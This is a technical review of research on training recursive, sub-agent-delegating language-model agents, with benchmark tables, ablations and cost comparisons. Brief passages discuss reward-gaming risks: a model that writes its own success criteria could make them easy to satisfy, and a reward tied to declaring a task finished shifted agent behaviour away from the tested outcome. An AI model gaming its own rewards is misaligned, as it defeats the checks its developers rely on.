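TextCraft-Synth uses recipes generated by a program, for items with names such as "m5_i3", so a model cannot rely on what it knows about Minecraft. Easy tasks have recipe trees two or three levels deep, medium tasks four to six, and hard tasks seven to nine. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium tasks only. The single agent was the same model, trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks without delegation.

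In one setting, the context window was 8K (about 8,000 tokens) in both training and evaluation. In the other, it was 40K in training and 256K in evaluation. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Difficulty | Single agent, 8K | Recursive agent, 8K | Single agent, 40K/256K | Recursive agent, 40K/256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Medium | 17 | 96 | 87 | 98 |
| Hard | 0 | 88 | 20 | 88 |
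| All | 24 | 95 | 73 | 96 |

An 8K context window hardly affects the recursive agent, because each agent in the tree needs only a short history, but it severely limits the single agent. The comparison at 8K therefore mainly shows that recursion can make up for limited context. With the larger window, the single agent almost matches the recursive agent on easy tasks and trails it by 11 points on medium ones, but it solves only 20% of hard tasks, while the recursive agent solves 88%.

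Even in this setting, the single agent's long history may have hurt its performance. On the hard tasks that both agents solved, the single agent read an average of about 34,000 tokens per step. Since its history started almost empty and grew, the history probably passed the training runs' 40K-token limit well before the end of these tasks.

The trained single agent still did worse than the recursive agent when given more attempts. Gandhi and colleagues let it try each task up to 25 times and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is generous because it assumes that the agent can undo its crafting between attempts and that someone can recognise the successful one. The single agent then solved 48% of hard tasks and used about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. Across all difficulties, its success rate levelled off at 87% after 15 attempts. Lyu and colleagues trained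 their own RAO agent, with at most three levels of delegation, and it solved 70% of their hard tasks, so the method has also worked for another group.

The recursive agent adjusted how deeply it delegated, and in successful runs the depth of the execution tree closely followed the depth of the recipes. Training runs were limited to six levels, but the agent went deeper on hard tasks in evaluation. The scaffold made this easier, because the recipe lookup function also returns each item's crafting depth and the prompt recommends recursive delegation for complex tasks. The agent therefore did not have to work out how deep a task was, though it still had to learn to carry out the deeper plans.

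Recursion also saved time when subtasks could run in parallel. The recursive agent was 1.8 times as fast as a single agent on medium tasks and 2.5 times as fast on hard ones, but slightly slower on easy ones. Gandhi and colleagues ran one task at a time on a machine with eight data-centre chips, each holding a copy of the model. A single agent makes its calls one after another, so it can use only one copy at a time, while parallel sub-agents can use all eight. The gain might be smaller on a busy server.

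### Transcripts that do not fit in the window

Oolong-Real consists of questions about transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, such as which spells came up. Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights. Their training service limited the context window to 32K tokens, but even the shortest transcripts need about 55K. They trained on questions that need fewer than about 60K tokens and tested on 650 questions that need 55K to 175K. GPT-5-mini again scored the sub-agents.

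The recursive agent's average reward, out of 1, was 0.320, compared with 0.203 for the trained single agent. Both did worse on longer transcripts, but the recursive agent stayed ahead:

| Transcript length | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 55K | 0.351 | 0.454 |
| 118K | 0.183 | 0.315 |
| 175K | 0.129 | 0.249 |

The recursive agent is not far behind some much larger models from 2025, such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which both score 0.37.

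The two agents learned different strategies. The single agent could not print the whole transcript, so it relied on pattern-matching code, which is fast but often wrong. The recursive agent cut the transcript into pieces and had a sub-agent read each one. Between about the 40th and 80th training updates, however, the root agent started printing the entire input, which filled its context window, and then went back to delegating.

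Gandhi and colleagues also guided the recursive agent towards reading. Its prompt forbids pattern matching, while the single agent's prompt allows it when the agent is certain it will work. They told the judge to fail any sub-agent that answered by pattern matching, because it is generally unreliable. The single agent had no sub-agents, so it never received this signal. Some of the gap may therefore come from teaching only the recursive agent to read, although the single agent had no room to read everything.

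Repeated attempts brought the single agent closer to the recursive agent here than in the crafting game. With 25 attempts and a perfect judge to pick the best, the single agent scored 0.291. Gandhi and colleagues point out that this took 197 steps, compared with 60 for the recursive agent. The difference in tokens is much smaller. On questions where both agents scored above zero, the single agent used about 15,000 tokens per attempt, so 25 attempts would use about 378,000, compared with 325,000 for the recursive agent. The recursive agent therefore scored slightly higher with a similar number of tokens and without a perfect judge.

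Gandhi and colleagues also tried Chain-of-Agents, an earlier scaffold in which agents read a document one chunk after another and pass a summary along. It scored 0.203 with the model trained as a single agent. They take this as evidence that a model should train in the structure it will later use. But the chain took 5.5 steps per question, a small fraction of what the recursive agent used, so part of the difference in scores may come from the number of steps.

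### Web research, where subtasks must wait for each other

DeepDive's questions require many web searches, and each search often depends on the previous answer. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on them for 75 updates, with a 40K window in training, a 256K window in evaluation and a maximum depth of 4. On 50 held-out questions, the recursive agent answered 40% correctly and the trained single agent 24%. That is 20 questions against 12, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

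The recursive agent was also about 18 times slower on the questions that both answered, because its sub-agents could rarely run at the same time. The single agent took only about five steps on those questions, although it could take 100 in training and far more in evaluation. Reinforcement learning taught it to search briefly, while the recursive agent learned to keep going. The difference may be an advantage of recursion, or 75 updates may have been too few for the single agent.

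The recursive agent delegated to an average depth of 2.9 on questions that both agents answered, and to a depth of 4 on questions that only it answered. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the agent uses more computation on harder questions. But 4 was the maximum depth allowed, so the limit may have stopped the agent from going deeper, or the agent may have delegated more than it needed to.

The gain is perhaps surprising, because the subtasks depend on each other. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, model a run as a graph of dependencies and look for links whose removal would split it into independent parts. They find that sub-agents tend to help when few such links connect the parts, and that a single agent is often better when the parts are tightly coupled. On this account, a multi-stage question may suit delegation because each stage needs little more than the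 previous answer. Yuan and colleagues also found that deeper recursion does not reliably help.

Gandhi and colleagues found no lasting benefit from recursion on ART-E, an easier research task in which an agent answers a question by finding one relevant email in a user's inbox. With Qwen3-14B, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

### What the extra agents cost

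The following averages cover tasks that both agents solved or, for Oolong-Real, tasks on which both scored above zero. The TextCraft-Synth figures are for the larger context window.

| Benchmark | Agent | Steps | Seconds | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth | Single | 54 | 35.7 | 1,029,000 |
| | Recursive | 115 | 19.8 | 196,000 |
| Oolong-Real | Single | 7.1 | 12.6 | 15,100 |
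| | Recursive | 61.5 | 175.4 | 324,800 |
| DeepDive | Single | 5.2 | 13.3 | 19,900 |
| | Recursive | 121.2 | 233.0 | 561,400 |

In the crafting game, both agents learned to work through long tasks, and the recursive agent processed fewer tokens because it reread less history. On the other two benchmarks, the recursive agent worked much longer than the single agent, using 22 times as many tokens on Oolong-Real and 28 times as many on DeepDive.

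DeepDive is the weakest of the three results because the single agent could have answered each question 28 times with the computation used for one recursive run, and a majority vote over those answers might have closed some of the eight-question gap. Gandhi and colleagues tested repeated attempts only on the other two benchmarks. They acknowledge that future evaluations should measure how efficiently agents use computation as well as how often they succeed.

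Training time is harder to compare. Gandhi and colleagues report that recursive agents learn in fewer updates, but each update involves a whole tree of agents. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, RAO and a single agent each took roughly 29 hours to train in the crafting game. In the cooking game, where the agents share tools and often have to wait for each other, RAO took 13 hours and the single agent took about 8.

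### Which parts of the method matter

To find out what each part of RAO contributes, Gandhi and colleagues trained four versions for 100 updates on medium crafting tasks. In two of them, every sub-agent received the root agent's reward instead of its own, and two had no depth weights. The table gives success rates in percent:

| | Each sub-agent has its own reward | Sub-agents get the root agent's reward |
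|---|---|---|
| With depth weights | 89 | 79 |
| Without depth weights | 75 | 61 |

Both parts help, and the depth weights help slightly more. Depth weights add 14 points when sub-agents have their own rewards and 18 when they do not. Separate rewards add 10 points with depth weights and 14 without. Together they raise success by 28 points. However, training lasted only 100 updates, so the table shows how quickly each version learns rather than how well it would do with longer training.

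Infini-AI-Lab's *TextCraft (Recursive Agent)*, a public training recipe modelled on RAO, suggests that a simpler method can also work well. All agents in a tree share one reward, with no depth weights or delegation bonus. In a longer run, validation accuracy for Qwen3-4B rose from about 41% after 20 updates to about 80% after 500, with a peak of 85%. The tasks use the original Minecraft recipes, which the model may partly know, and there is no single-agent baseline. The run shows that a model can learn to work in a recursive scaffold without RAO's refinements, but not how much better it would do with them.

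*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) describes another attempt, which failed at the reinforcement learning stage. Sandlund first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3.6-35B to read long documents by delegating parts of them, then applied reinforcement learning with a model judging the sub-agents, as in RAO. The results varied widely, and Qwen settled on simpler strategies that made it worse overall. Sandlund suspects that the method needs more computation and a baseline from several attempts at the same subtask, which RAO's root-based baseline doesn't require. Running each subtask several times would increase the computation needed for each tree.

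The scaffolds may also explain part of the difference. Sandlund's agents had only two tools, one for reading a range of the document and one for starting a sub-agent. Gandhi and colleagues' agents could write code to split the text and combine the answers, and their prompts recommended a strategy, including how large to make the pieces. Sandlund thinks that models have little knowledge of how to split tasks in such a minimal scaffold, and that reinforcement learning on a modest budget explores too little to find a good method.

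### Small models and familiar subtasks

Gandhi and colleagues' models have 4 to 30 billion weights, while K2.5 has about a trillion. A small model has more to gain from dividing a task because it runs into difficulty sooner on its own. A larger model might need less help or delegate well enough without this training.

The main baseline throughout is a trained single agent, so the results show how much recursion helps a trained model, but not how much training improves the recursive system.

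Gandhi and colleagues also trained a separate model for each benchmark, so their results do not show whether practice at delegating in one domain helps in another. Within each domain, the subtasks closely resemble the task they come from. Making a crafting ingredient is a smaller crafting task, and reading part of a transcript is much like reading all of it. In a software project, by contrast, one sub-agent might find the relevant code, another write a change and a third test it. Skill at the parent task would help less with such subtasks, and training on the easier subtasks would prepare the model less well for the parent task.

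RAO is also harder to apply to larger projects because it has to complete the tree before it can score the root agent. This is feasible when a run takes a few minutes. A project with a thousand agents working for days, like the C compiler that Huang and colleagues' system built, would be far too slow to repeat eight times for every training task. Gandhi and colleagues suggest training on substitutes that need less computation, but leave open how to design them so that what the model learns from them carries over to the full task.

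## Does the gain come from the scaffold, from the training or from the two together?

RAO's experiments did not include an untrained recursive agent, so they did not cover all four combinations of training and delegation. Lyu and colleagues tested all four with Qwen3-4B while developing their training method, SERA (Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents).

Lyu and colleagues used two games. TextCraft-Synth is a crafting game with an "extreme" level above the hard one. TextWorld-Sync is a cooking game in which agents share one kitchen, so a knife that one agent picks up is unavailable to the others. A cooking task counts as solved only when the agents have prepared and eaten every dish. The table gives average success rates in percent. The trained single agent is the better of two that they trained with different algorithms.

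| Agent | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained single agent | 23.10 | 13.00 |
| Untrained recursive agent | 26.37 | 16.79 |
| Trained single agent | 33.07 | 39.29 |
| Recursive agent trained with RAO | 68.93 | 51.93 |

In both games, delegation and training together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. In the crafting game, delegation alone adds 3.3 points and training alone adds 10.0. If these gains simply added up, the trained recursive agent would score 36.3%, but it scores about 33 points higher. In the cooking game, the separate gains of 3.8 and 26.3 points would bring the score to 43.1%, and the actual score is about 9 points higher.

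### Why the surplus differs between the games

The same calculation for each difficulty level shows where the surplus comes from. "Predicted" is the untrained single agent's score plus the two separate gains.

| Level | Crafting, predicted | Crafting, actual | Cooking, predicted | Cooking, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.3 | 99.1 | 126.8 | 99.0 |
| Medium | 45.9 | 89.1 | 45.5 | 85.6 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
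| Extreme | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

On easy cooking tasks, adding the separate gains from delegation and training gives a predicted score of 127%, which is impossible. Delegation alone doubles the untrained model's score, and training alone raises it to 99%, which leaves almost no room for the combination to do better. These tasks lower the cooking game's average surplus over the prediction. On medium tasks, the surplus is about 40 points in both games.

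The games differ mainly on hard tasks, where the surplus is 70 points in crafting and 20 in cooking. Crafting splits into parts that barely affect each other, and a program can check each part exactly. In cooking, a sub-agent can make its own dish correctly and still delay another sub-agent by keeping the only knife. Some subtasks can't start until another agent has opened a door. RAO also had to rely on a language model to judge the cooking subtasks. The cooking agents trained partly on hard and extreme tasks, while the crafting agents trained only on medium ones, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the low cooking score.

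Delegation without training can even do harm. On medium cooking tasks, it cut the untrained model's success rate from 25.4% to 13.0%.

### Could the single agent have finished the hard tasks?

The single agents scored zero on all hard and extreme tasks in both games, with or without training. A score of zero after hundreds of training updates suggests that something other than a lack of skill held them back.

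Lyu and colleagues allowed each agent 20 steps and list no separate limit for single agents. A root agent with ten sub-agents would therefore have 220 steps in total, compared with 20 for a single agent. Gandhi and colleagues allowed their trained single agent 20,000 steps in evaluation. On tasks that both this agent and their recursive agent solved, the single agent averaged 11 steps at the easy level, 60 at medium and 252 at hard.

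One step can contain several crafting commands, so a hard task is not strictly impossible in 20 steps. But Lyu and colleagues also limited each reply in the crafting game to 512 tokens, so a single agent could write only about 10,000 tokens per run. Gandhi and colleagues' single agent wrote about 26,000 on the hard tasks it solved. Lyu and colleagues' context length was also tight, at 10,240 tokens, close to the 8K window that severely limited Gandhi and colleagues' single agent.

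These limits probably account for much of the 33-point surplus. Nearly half of it comes from hard tasks, and the medium tasks would also have been difficult to finish in 20 steps. The easy crafting tasks are the fairest test, since they usually fit within the limit. Their surplus is about ten points, although scores close to 100% leave little room for a larger one. The experiment mainly shows that a small model can learn to use delegation to get around tight limits. Where developers can loosen those limits, a single agent might achieve part of the gain.

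The agents also used unequal amounts of computation in training, because all agents in a game received the same number of updates and a recursive agent does more work per update. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many tokens each agent used in evaluation, and they did not give the single agent extra attempts. Extra attempts would hardly help on tasks that it cannot finish within the step limit, so a fairer test would raise that limit before adding attempts.

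### The same comparison in other experiments

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar four-way comparison with Qwen3-4B on web research. A lead agent with no search tools of its own can launch up to ten sub-agents at a time, and the sub-agents cannot delegate further. Reinforcement learning trains the lead agent and sub-agents together, giving them all the same credit for a run. The main task is to fill in a table of facts about many items, scored by how many cells are right. The single agent had 50 turns, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one in the crafting game.

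Other four-way comparisons come from the folding agent that Sun and colleagues trained from a 36-billion-weight model. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B in *TreeFlex*. The table gives these results in percent. Its last three rows are for BrowseComp-Plus, and the window shown is the single agent's.

| Task | Neither | Delegation only | Training only | Both | Predicted |
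|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of web facts | 20.1 | 31.2 | 28.1 | 40.0 | 39.2 |
| Short factual questions | 48.3 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| 36B model, 32K window | 28.6 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| 36B model, 327K window | 47.8 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 48.2 |
| 4B model, 32K window | 36.2 | 33.1 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 38.4 |

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, delegation and training each helped, and their combined gain was within one point of the sum of their separate gains. Neither made the other more valuable, but that may depend on the number of sub-agents. As the number rose to ten, the untrained lead agent began to do worse, while the trained one kept improving. Xu and colleagues suspect that conflicting reports overwhelm a lead agent that has not learned to combine them.

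For the 36-billion-weight model, the surplus rises from 4 points to 14 when the single agent's window grows from 32K to 327K. The longer window raises the untrained single agent's score by 19 points and the trained one's by only 9, so training seems to add less to the single agent when the window is longer. Loosening the single agent's limits therefore does not always shrink the surplus, and a rerun of the crafting game with looser limits could produce a larger or smaller one.

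The reward matters too. When trained without Sun and colleagues' penalties for badly organised work, the folding agent scored 56.7%, slightly below the 58.0% expected from the separate gains with the 32K window. In that comparison, training the model to succeed inside the scaffold was not enough to produce a surplus, which appeared only when the penalties also taught it how to delegate.

The surplus in these experiments ranges from about −1 to 14 points, so the crafting game's 33 points are an outlier. That game also has the tightest limits and the most easily divided tasks.

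### Does a low untrained score mean that a model can't delegate?

Qwen3-4B gained only three or four points from untrained delegation in Lyu and colleagues' two games. They conclude that a model needs explicit training as well as a way to delegate. But a model may fail in a new scaffold for reasons that have little to do with splitting tasks.

*Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) separates knowing how to solve a task from knowing how to operate a scaffold. On tasks with patient records, untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded 36% of the time in one scaffold and 4% in another, which works through a computer terminal. The researchers then trained the model for the terminal scaffold in two ways. One used successful solutions recorded in other scaffolds. The other, "rehearsal", used instructions that dictate every operation, so the model practises using the scaffold without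 having to work out a solution. In the terminal scaffold, the model scored 2.0% after training on solutions alone, 9.5% after rehearsal alone and 34.4% after both.

None of those scaffolds involves delegation, but the same thing could have happened in the crafting game. Part of what Qwen3-4B learned from RAO may have been how to write valid calls to sub-agents and read their replies. If so, a short period of practice on prescribed splits would raise the untrained recursive agent's score, leaving less of the gain to attribute to reinforcement learning. Scaffolds do make a large difference in coding, where *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found that the gaps between them remained substantially larger than the gains from training in several at once.

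Sometimes better instructions are enough to improve a model's results. Li and colleagues ran the folding agent with Qwen3.5-9B on the software issues in SWE-Bench Verified. With the original prompt, the untrained model opened a branch in only 2 of 1,500 runs and solved 31.7% of the issues. A new prompt with instructions to divide each repair into small branches, each with one result that the model could check, raised the score to 49.5% without training. Reinforcement learning with the original prompt reached 43.3%. The new prompt also led to longer runs, with 132 turns on average instead of 34, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

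Training on top of the better prompt lowered the score to 45.2%, because a mismatch between the training reward and the test outweighed what the model had learned. In training, the model earned a reward only if it declared the task finished, while the test graded whatever code it left behind. With training, the share of runs that fixed the issue without declaring it finished fell from 18.1% to 4.4%.

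Larger models may also start out better at delegation. In Li and colleagues' tests on BrowseComp-Plus, the folding scaffold lowered the score of an untrained model with 4 billion weights by 3.1 points but raised that of an untrained model with 30 billion weights by 3.5. GPT-5 gained from sub-agents in some of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 gained from written tips in the exercise by Zhang and Khattab, though neither model had been trained for the scaffold. Training has less to add when a model already delegates well. The four-way comparisons above cover only models with 4 and 36 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the size of the surplus in a frontier model.

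### What SERA adds to RAO

RAO gives each sub-agent a yes-or-no score, so one that barely succeeds gets as much credit as one that does the job well. The score also doesn't show whether the subtask was worth delegating. SERA changes both the score and the credit for splitting the task.

The new score uses weighted success criteria that a parent writes before its sub-agent starts. Suppose the agent making books for the bookshelf assigns a sub-agent to make nine sheets of paper. It might assign 0.6 to having nine new sheets in the inventory, 0.3 to leaving the leather unused and 0.1 to reporting the number made. A sub-agent that makes the paper and leaves the leather unused but omits the report scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If it makes only six sheets, the subtask is unfinished and the score is 0, even if the leather is unused. The same model applies the criteria in a separate call, and the result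 replaces RAO's 1 or 0 as the sub-agent's reward.

A model that writes and applies its own criteria could learn to make them easy to satisfy. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the writing of criteria against an outside check. At a point where an agent delegates, the training program copies the state of the game and runs the subtask eight times. A program or judge labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the model scores all of them by the criteria already written. For every pair of a successful attempt *i* and a failed attempt *j*, the loss is

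max(0, δ − s_i + s_j)

where s is an attempt's score and δ is the margin by which a success should beat a failure. With a margin of 0.2, a success that scores 0.9 and a failure that scores 0.5 give no loss, because the gap is wide enough. If another failure scores 0.8, the loss for that pair is 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.1. The average over the two pairs is 0.05, and the reward for writing those criteria is −0.05. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, there are no pairs to compare, and the program skips the group.

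The last addition is the leaf-coverage reward. In a successful run, it credits each delegation with its branch's share of the tree's leaves, which are the agents that delegate nothing. The bookshelf tree has two leaves, the agents making planks and paper. The paper agent works under the book agent, so delegating the books earns 1/2. If the book agent instead divided the paper among three sub-agents, the tree would have four leaves and delegating the books would earn 3/4 for the same work. Lyu and colleagues count all leaves equally and suggest weighting them by importance in future.

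Each training update uses only one of these signals. In every 20 updates, 16 train the agents' ordinary work, 2 train the choice of splits and 2 train the writing of criteria. The total number of updates is the same as for RAO.

### Which parts of SERA help

SERA solved 74.31% of crafting tasks, 5.4 points more than RAO, and 65.07% of cooking tasks, 13.1 points more. Lyu and colleagues also tested partial versions of SERA. The last column shows the number of calls to the outside judge during training for the cooking game.

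| Method | Crafting | Cooking | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.93 | 51.93 | 148,000 |
| RAO with leaf-coverage reward | 68.93 | 51.33 | 84,000 |
| RAO with training in writing criteria | 72.47 | 45.62 | 251,000 |
| Self-written criteria, writing untrained | 72.26 | 51.10 | 0 |
| Self-written criteria, writing trained | 74.84 | 60.26 | 44,000 |
| Full SERA | 74.31 | 65.07 | 36,000 |

Self-written criteria help a little in the crafting game even if the model was never trained to write them, but in the cooking game they help only after that training, which adds nine points. Lyu and colleagues argue that learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them, because the same weights do both. The version that fell to 45.62% is evidence against a strong form of this claim. It learned to write criteria, but its sub-agents still received yes-or-no rewards, so the criteria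 never affected how it learned to cook. It succeeded on 5% of hard cooking tasks, compared with 20% for RAO.

The leaf-coverage reward raises the cooking score by another five points when combined with trained criteria, but it has no clear effect in the crafting game or when added to RAO. That makes sense if dividing a task well matters most when its subtasks can interfere with each other.

In the cooking game, SERA called the judge about a quarter as often as RAO and sent it 125 million tokens instead of 634 million. But the eight attempts at each subtask take time, and training took 24 hours, almost twice as long as RAO's. In the crafting game, where a free program does the checking and agents can run in parallel, SERA also took 24 hours but was faster than RAO.

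The model's own judgement was about as good a training signal as a much larger model's. In the crafting game, the trained agent scored 73.10% when a Kimi model wrote and applied the criteria, and 74.84% when the agent learned to write its own. The gap is close to the variation between runs. Lyu and colleagues also let the finished SERA agent try each part of a cooking task twice and keep the attempt it scored higher. This raised its average from 65.07% to 67.50%, a gain within the variation between runs. The untrained model gained nothing from the same procedure.

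Most tasks at the extreme level remain unsolved. In crafting, SERA solved 6.13% of them, and the version without the leaf-coverage reward solved 11.52%. The limit of three levels of delegation may be part of the reason, since Gandhi and colleagues' agent delegated about as deeply as the recipes required when it was allowed twelve levels in evaluation. In the cooking game, SERA solved 22.86% of extreme tasks, compared with 2.95% for RAO. Both had trained on extreme tasks, which made up 450 of the 1,500 tasks in the training set.

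## Does training on short tasks carry over to longer tasks and new subjects?

Gandhi and colleagues' crafting agent trained only on medium recipes but solved 88% of the hard ones. Developers want this kind of transfer because long tasks are slow and expensive to repeat thousands of times in training. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang and colleagues propose why a scaffold can produce it. They also test length generalisation (success on tasks longer than any seen in training) on inputs up to 64 times as long as the training inputs. *Reasoning Cache* achieves length generalisation without delegating to sub-agents, extending reasoning to about ten times its training length.

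### An unfamiliar task made of familiar calls

Models perform best on "in-distribution" inputs, meaning those that resemble their training data. Suppose a model has learned to label 100 customer messages by topic and must now label 10,000. A prompt containing the whole list would be 100 times as long as any in its training, and the model may not label messages as well at that length. In an RLM, the root agent can instead write a loop that sends the messages to sub-agents in batches of 20. The short list takes 5 calls and the long one takes 500, but every call contains 20 messages. The root agent's history hardly changes either, because the list stays in a variable and the same few lines of code work for both lengths.

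Zhang and colleagues call a run "locally in-distribution" if every model call in it is familiar, even though the task as a whole is new. A call counts as familiar if the model can respond reasonably to its prompt, even if the prompt did not appear in training. This definition makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the main evidence that a call was familiar is that the model handled it well.

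They also derive a lower limit on the score for a new task. With scores between 0 and 1, it is

new score ≥ 1 − e_train − e_root − e_exec

Here e_train is how far the trained system falls short of a perfect score on its training tasks, e_root is how much the root agent's choice of actions shifts on the new task, and e_exec is how much worse the same actions work there. The proof first replaces the root agent's choices while keeping the old task, then replaces the task while keeping the new choices. If the three errors are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, the system scores at least 0.70 on the new task.

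The formula is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a guarantee. Two programs that differ only in a search term count as different actions, so e_root can be large even when the root agent follows the same plan. But the formula does show that the root agent must repeat a good plan and the sub-agents must do their parts as well as before.

### One model in four settings

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, by reinforcement learning in four settings:

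- the plain model, with the whole input in its prompt
- Pi, an open-source coding agent with terminal commands, sub-agents and the input in a file
- an interpreter without sub-agents, a version of a scaffold called CodeAct
- an RLM of depth 1

For Pi, training covered both the root agent and the sub-agents. For the RLM, only the root agent's output counted.

The tests use longer versions of six training tasks. In MRCRv2, the model must return one particular passage from among several similar ones in a long conversation. In GraphWalks, it gets a list of links between nodes and must answer questions such as which nodes link to a given one. LongBench Pro contains many types of question about long documents. In Ada-LEval, the model must choose the best answer from a list of candidates. The other two are the list-labelling tasks OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs.

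The table gives scores out of 1 on the long versions, before and after training on a mixture of all six short versions. Lengths are in tokens.

| Task | Training length | Test length | Plain model | Pi | Interpreter only | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32K–64K | 2M–4M | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks | up to 128K | 256K–1M | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
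| LongBench Pro | 32K | 256K | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG | 32K | 256K | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8K | 32K | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval | 8K | 128K | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| Average | | | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.22 → 0.68 |

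These scores also allow the kind of four-way comparison Lyu and colleagues made. On average, training alone adds 3 points out of 100 to the plain model's score and the RLM scaffold alone adds 2, but together they add 47. That is about 42 points more than the sum of their separate gains, compared with 33 in the crafting game.

Tight context limits explain part of the surplus, as they did in the earlier case. The MRCRv2 conversations are far too long for the plain model's context window of about 262,000 tokens, even though the researchers used a standard technique to extend it. But the OOLONG-Pairs lists fit easily, and the surplus on that task is 53 points. The researchers also told the plain model to answer directly and switched off extended reasoning, so it did much less computation per question than the RLM. Some of the surplus may therefore come from the RLM's extra computation.

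The tests are small, with 50 questions for most tasks and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs, and the researchers used only one random seed. The 20 pair questions also appeared in training, with shorter lists. Reusing them is a fair way to isolate the effect of length, but it makes this a weaker test of how the model handles new tasks.

### When code was enough and when it was not

MRCRv2 and GraphWalks need little more than code. In one GraphWalks run, the RLM's root agent printed the beginning and end of the input, extracted the answer with one line of string processing and submitted it. It took three turns and started no sub-agents, both in training and on a longer graph, because the program does not depend on the graph's size. So the interpreter-only agent also improved on GraphWalks, from 0.14 to 0.84.

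The RLM's lead over the interpreter-only agent on MRCRv2 (0.88 against 0.56) probably has little to do with delegation. When trained on MRCRv2 alone, the RLM started sub-agents in at most 2% of runs. The RLM also cuts off printed output after 20,000 characters, while the interpreter-only agent returns all of it, so a single print command can fill its context window.

Code alone is not enough to solve OOLONG tasks. In one training run, the RLM's root agent split a list of 787 questions into batches of 20, had sub-agents label the questions, and counted the labels, reaching the correct answer with 41 sub-calls. On a list of 6,374 questions, it wrote essentially the same program, made 321 sub-calls, and again answered correctly.

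The interpreter-only agent fell from 0.14 to 0.00 on the long OOLONG lists, although its training included short ones. This is probably because it can print a short list and judge the questions itself, but a list eight times as long overflows its context window. If so, it learned a strategy that works only on short inputs.

Pi also had sub-agents, but scored 0.20 on OOLONG and 0.01 on OOLONG-Pairs after training. Its root agent can't start sub-agents from a loop in its code, and the researchers limited it to 30 turns and 100 sub-agents per run. The sub-agent limit would have ruled out the RLM's 321-call solution, but Pi could have stayed within it by giving each sub-agent a larger batch. Pi tended to give one sub-agent far too much work. On one OOLONG-Pairs task, it asked one sub-agent to label 787 questions, received 103 labels and based its answer on those.

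Part of the RLM's improvement comes from general skill with the scaffold. Training only on GraphWalks, which involves no classification, raised its score on OOLONG-Pairs from 0.18 to 0.39. Training only on short OOLONG-Pairs lists instead raised it to 0.72. Practice on an unrelated task was therefore enough for about 0.21 of the 0.54 gain, and the rest required practice on OOLONG-Pairs. This fits the distinction in *Learning What vs. Learning How* between operating a scaffold and solving a task.

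### The same strategy in a new subject

If the root agent learns a plan and leaves the subject matter to sub-agents, the plan might also work in other subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three pairs of tasks. In the first, the model trained on classifying general-knowledge questions and then had to identify spam in lists about four times as long. The other two pairs come from OBLIQ-Bench, where a model ranks documents by a property that keywords do not reveal. In the second pair, the model trained on finding texts with similar writing styles and then had to find mathematics problems with similar solution methods. In the third, it trained on political stances in tweets and then had to find particular errors in chatbot conversations.

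In the last pair, one training question asked for tweets that implicitly accused a Gulf monarchy of duplicity. One test question asked for conversations in which a chatbot, told to play a role, insisted that the role was its real identity. For both, the root agent wrote the same program, which sent each of 300 documents to a sub-agent for a relevance score from 1 to 10 and sorted the documents by score. The ranking scored 0.91 out of 1 in training and 0.77 in the new subject.

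The RLM transferred best in all three pairs, though the researchers publish those results only as curves. They do give scores on the same test subjects for the models trained on the mixture of six short tasks, which includes nothing from OBLIQ-Bench:

| Test subject | Plain model | Interpreter only | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.04 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.12 → 0.30 |
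| Chatbot conversations | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

The RLM gains the most in every row, but its scores on the two ranking tasks remain low. In the paired OBLIQ-Bench experiments, the researchers added the same hint to the prompts for both subjects, so some of the strategy the model used in both may have come from the hint.

### Are the calls really familiar?

Zhang and colleagues looked for two signs that the long runs were locally in-distribution. The first is whether the root agent behaves as it did in training. For each long run, they searched for the most similar training runs by comparing word counts:

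similarity = Σ_t min(a_t, b_t) / Σ_t max(a_t, b_t)

Here a_t and b_t are the counts of the word or code token *t* in the two runs. If one run contains "print" three times and "split" once, and the other contains each twice, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

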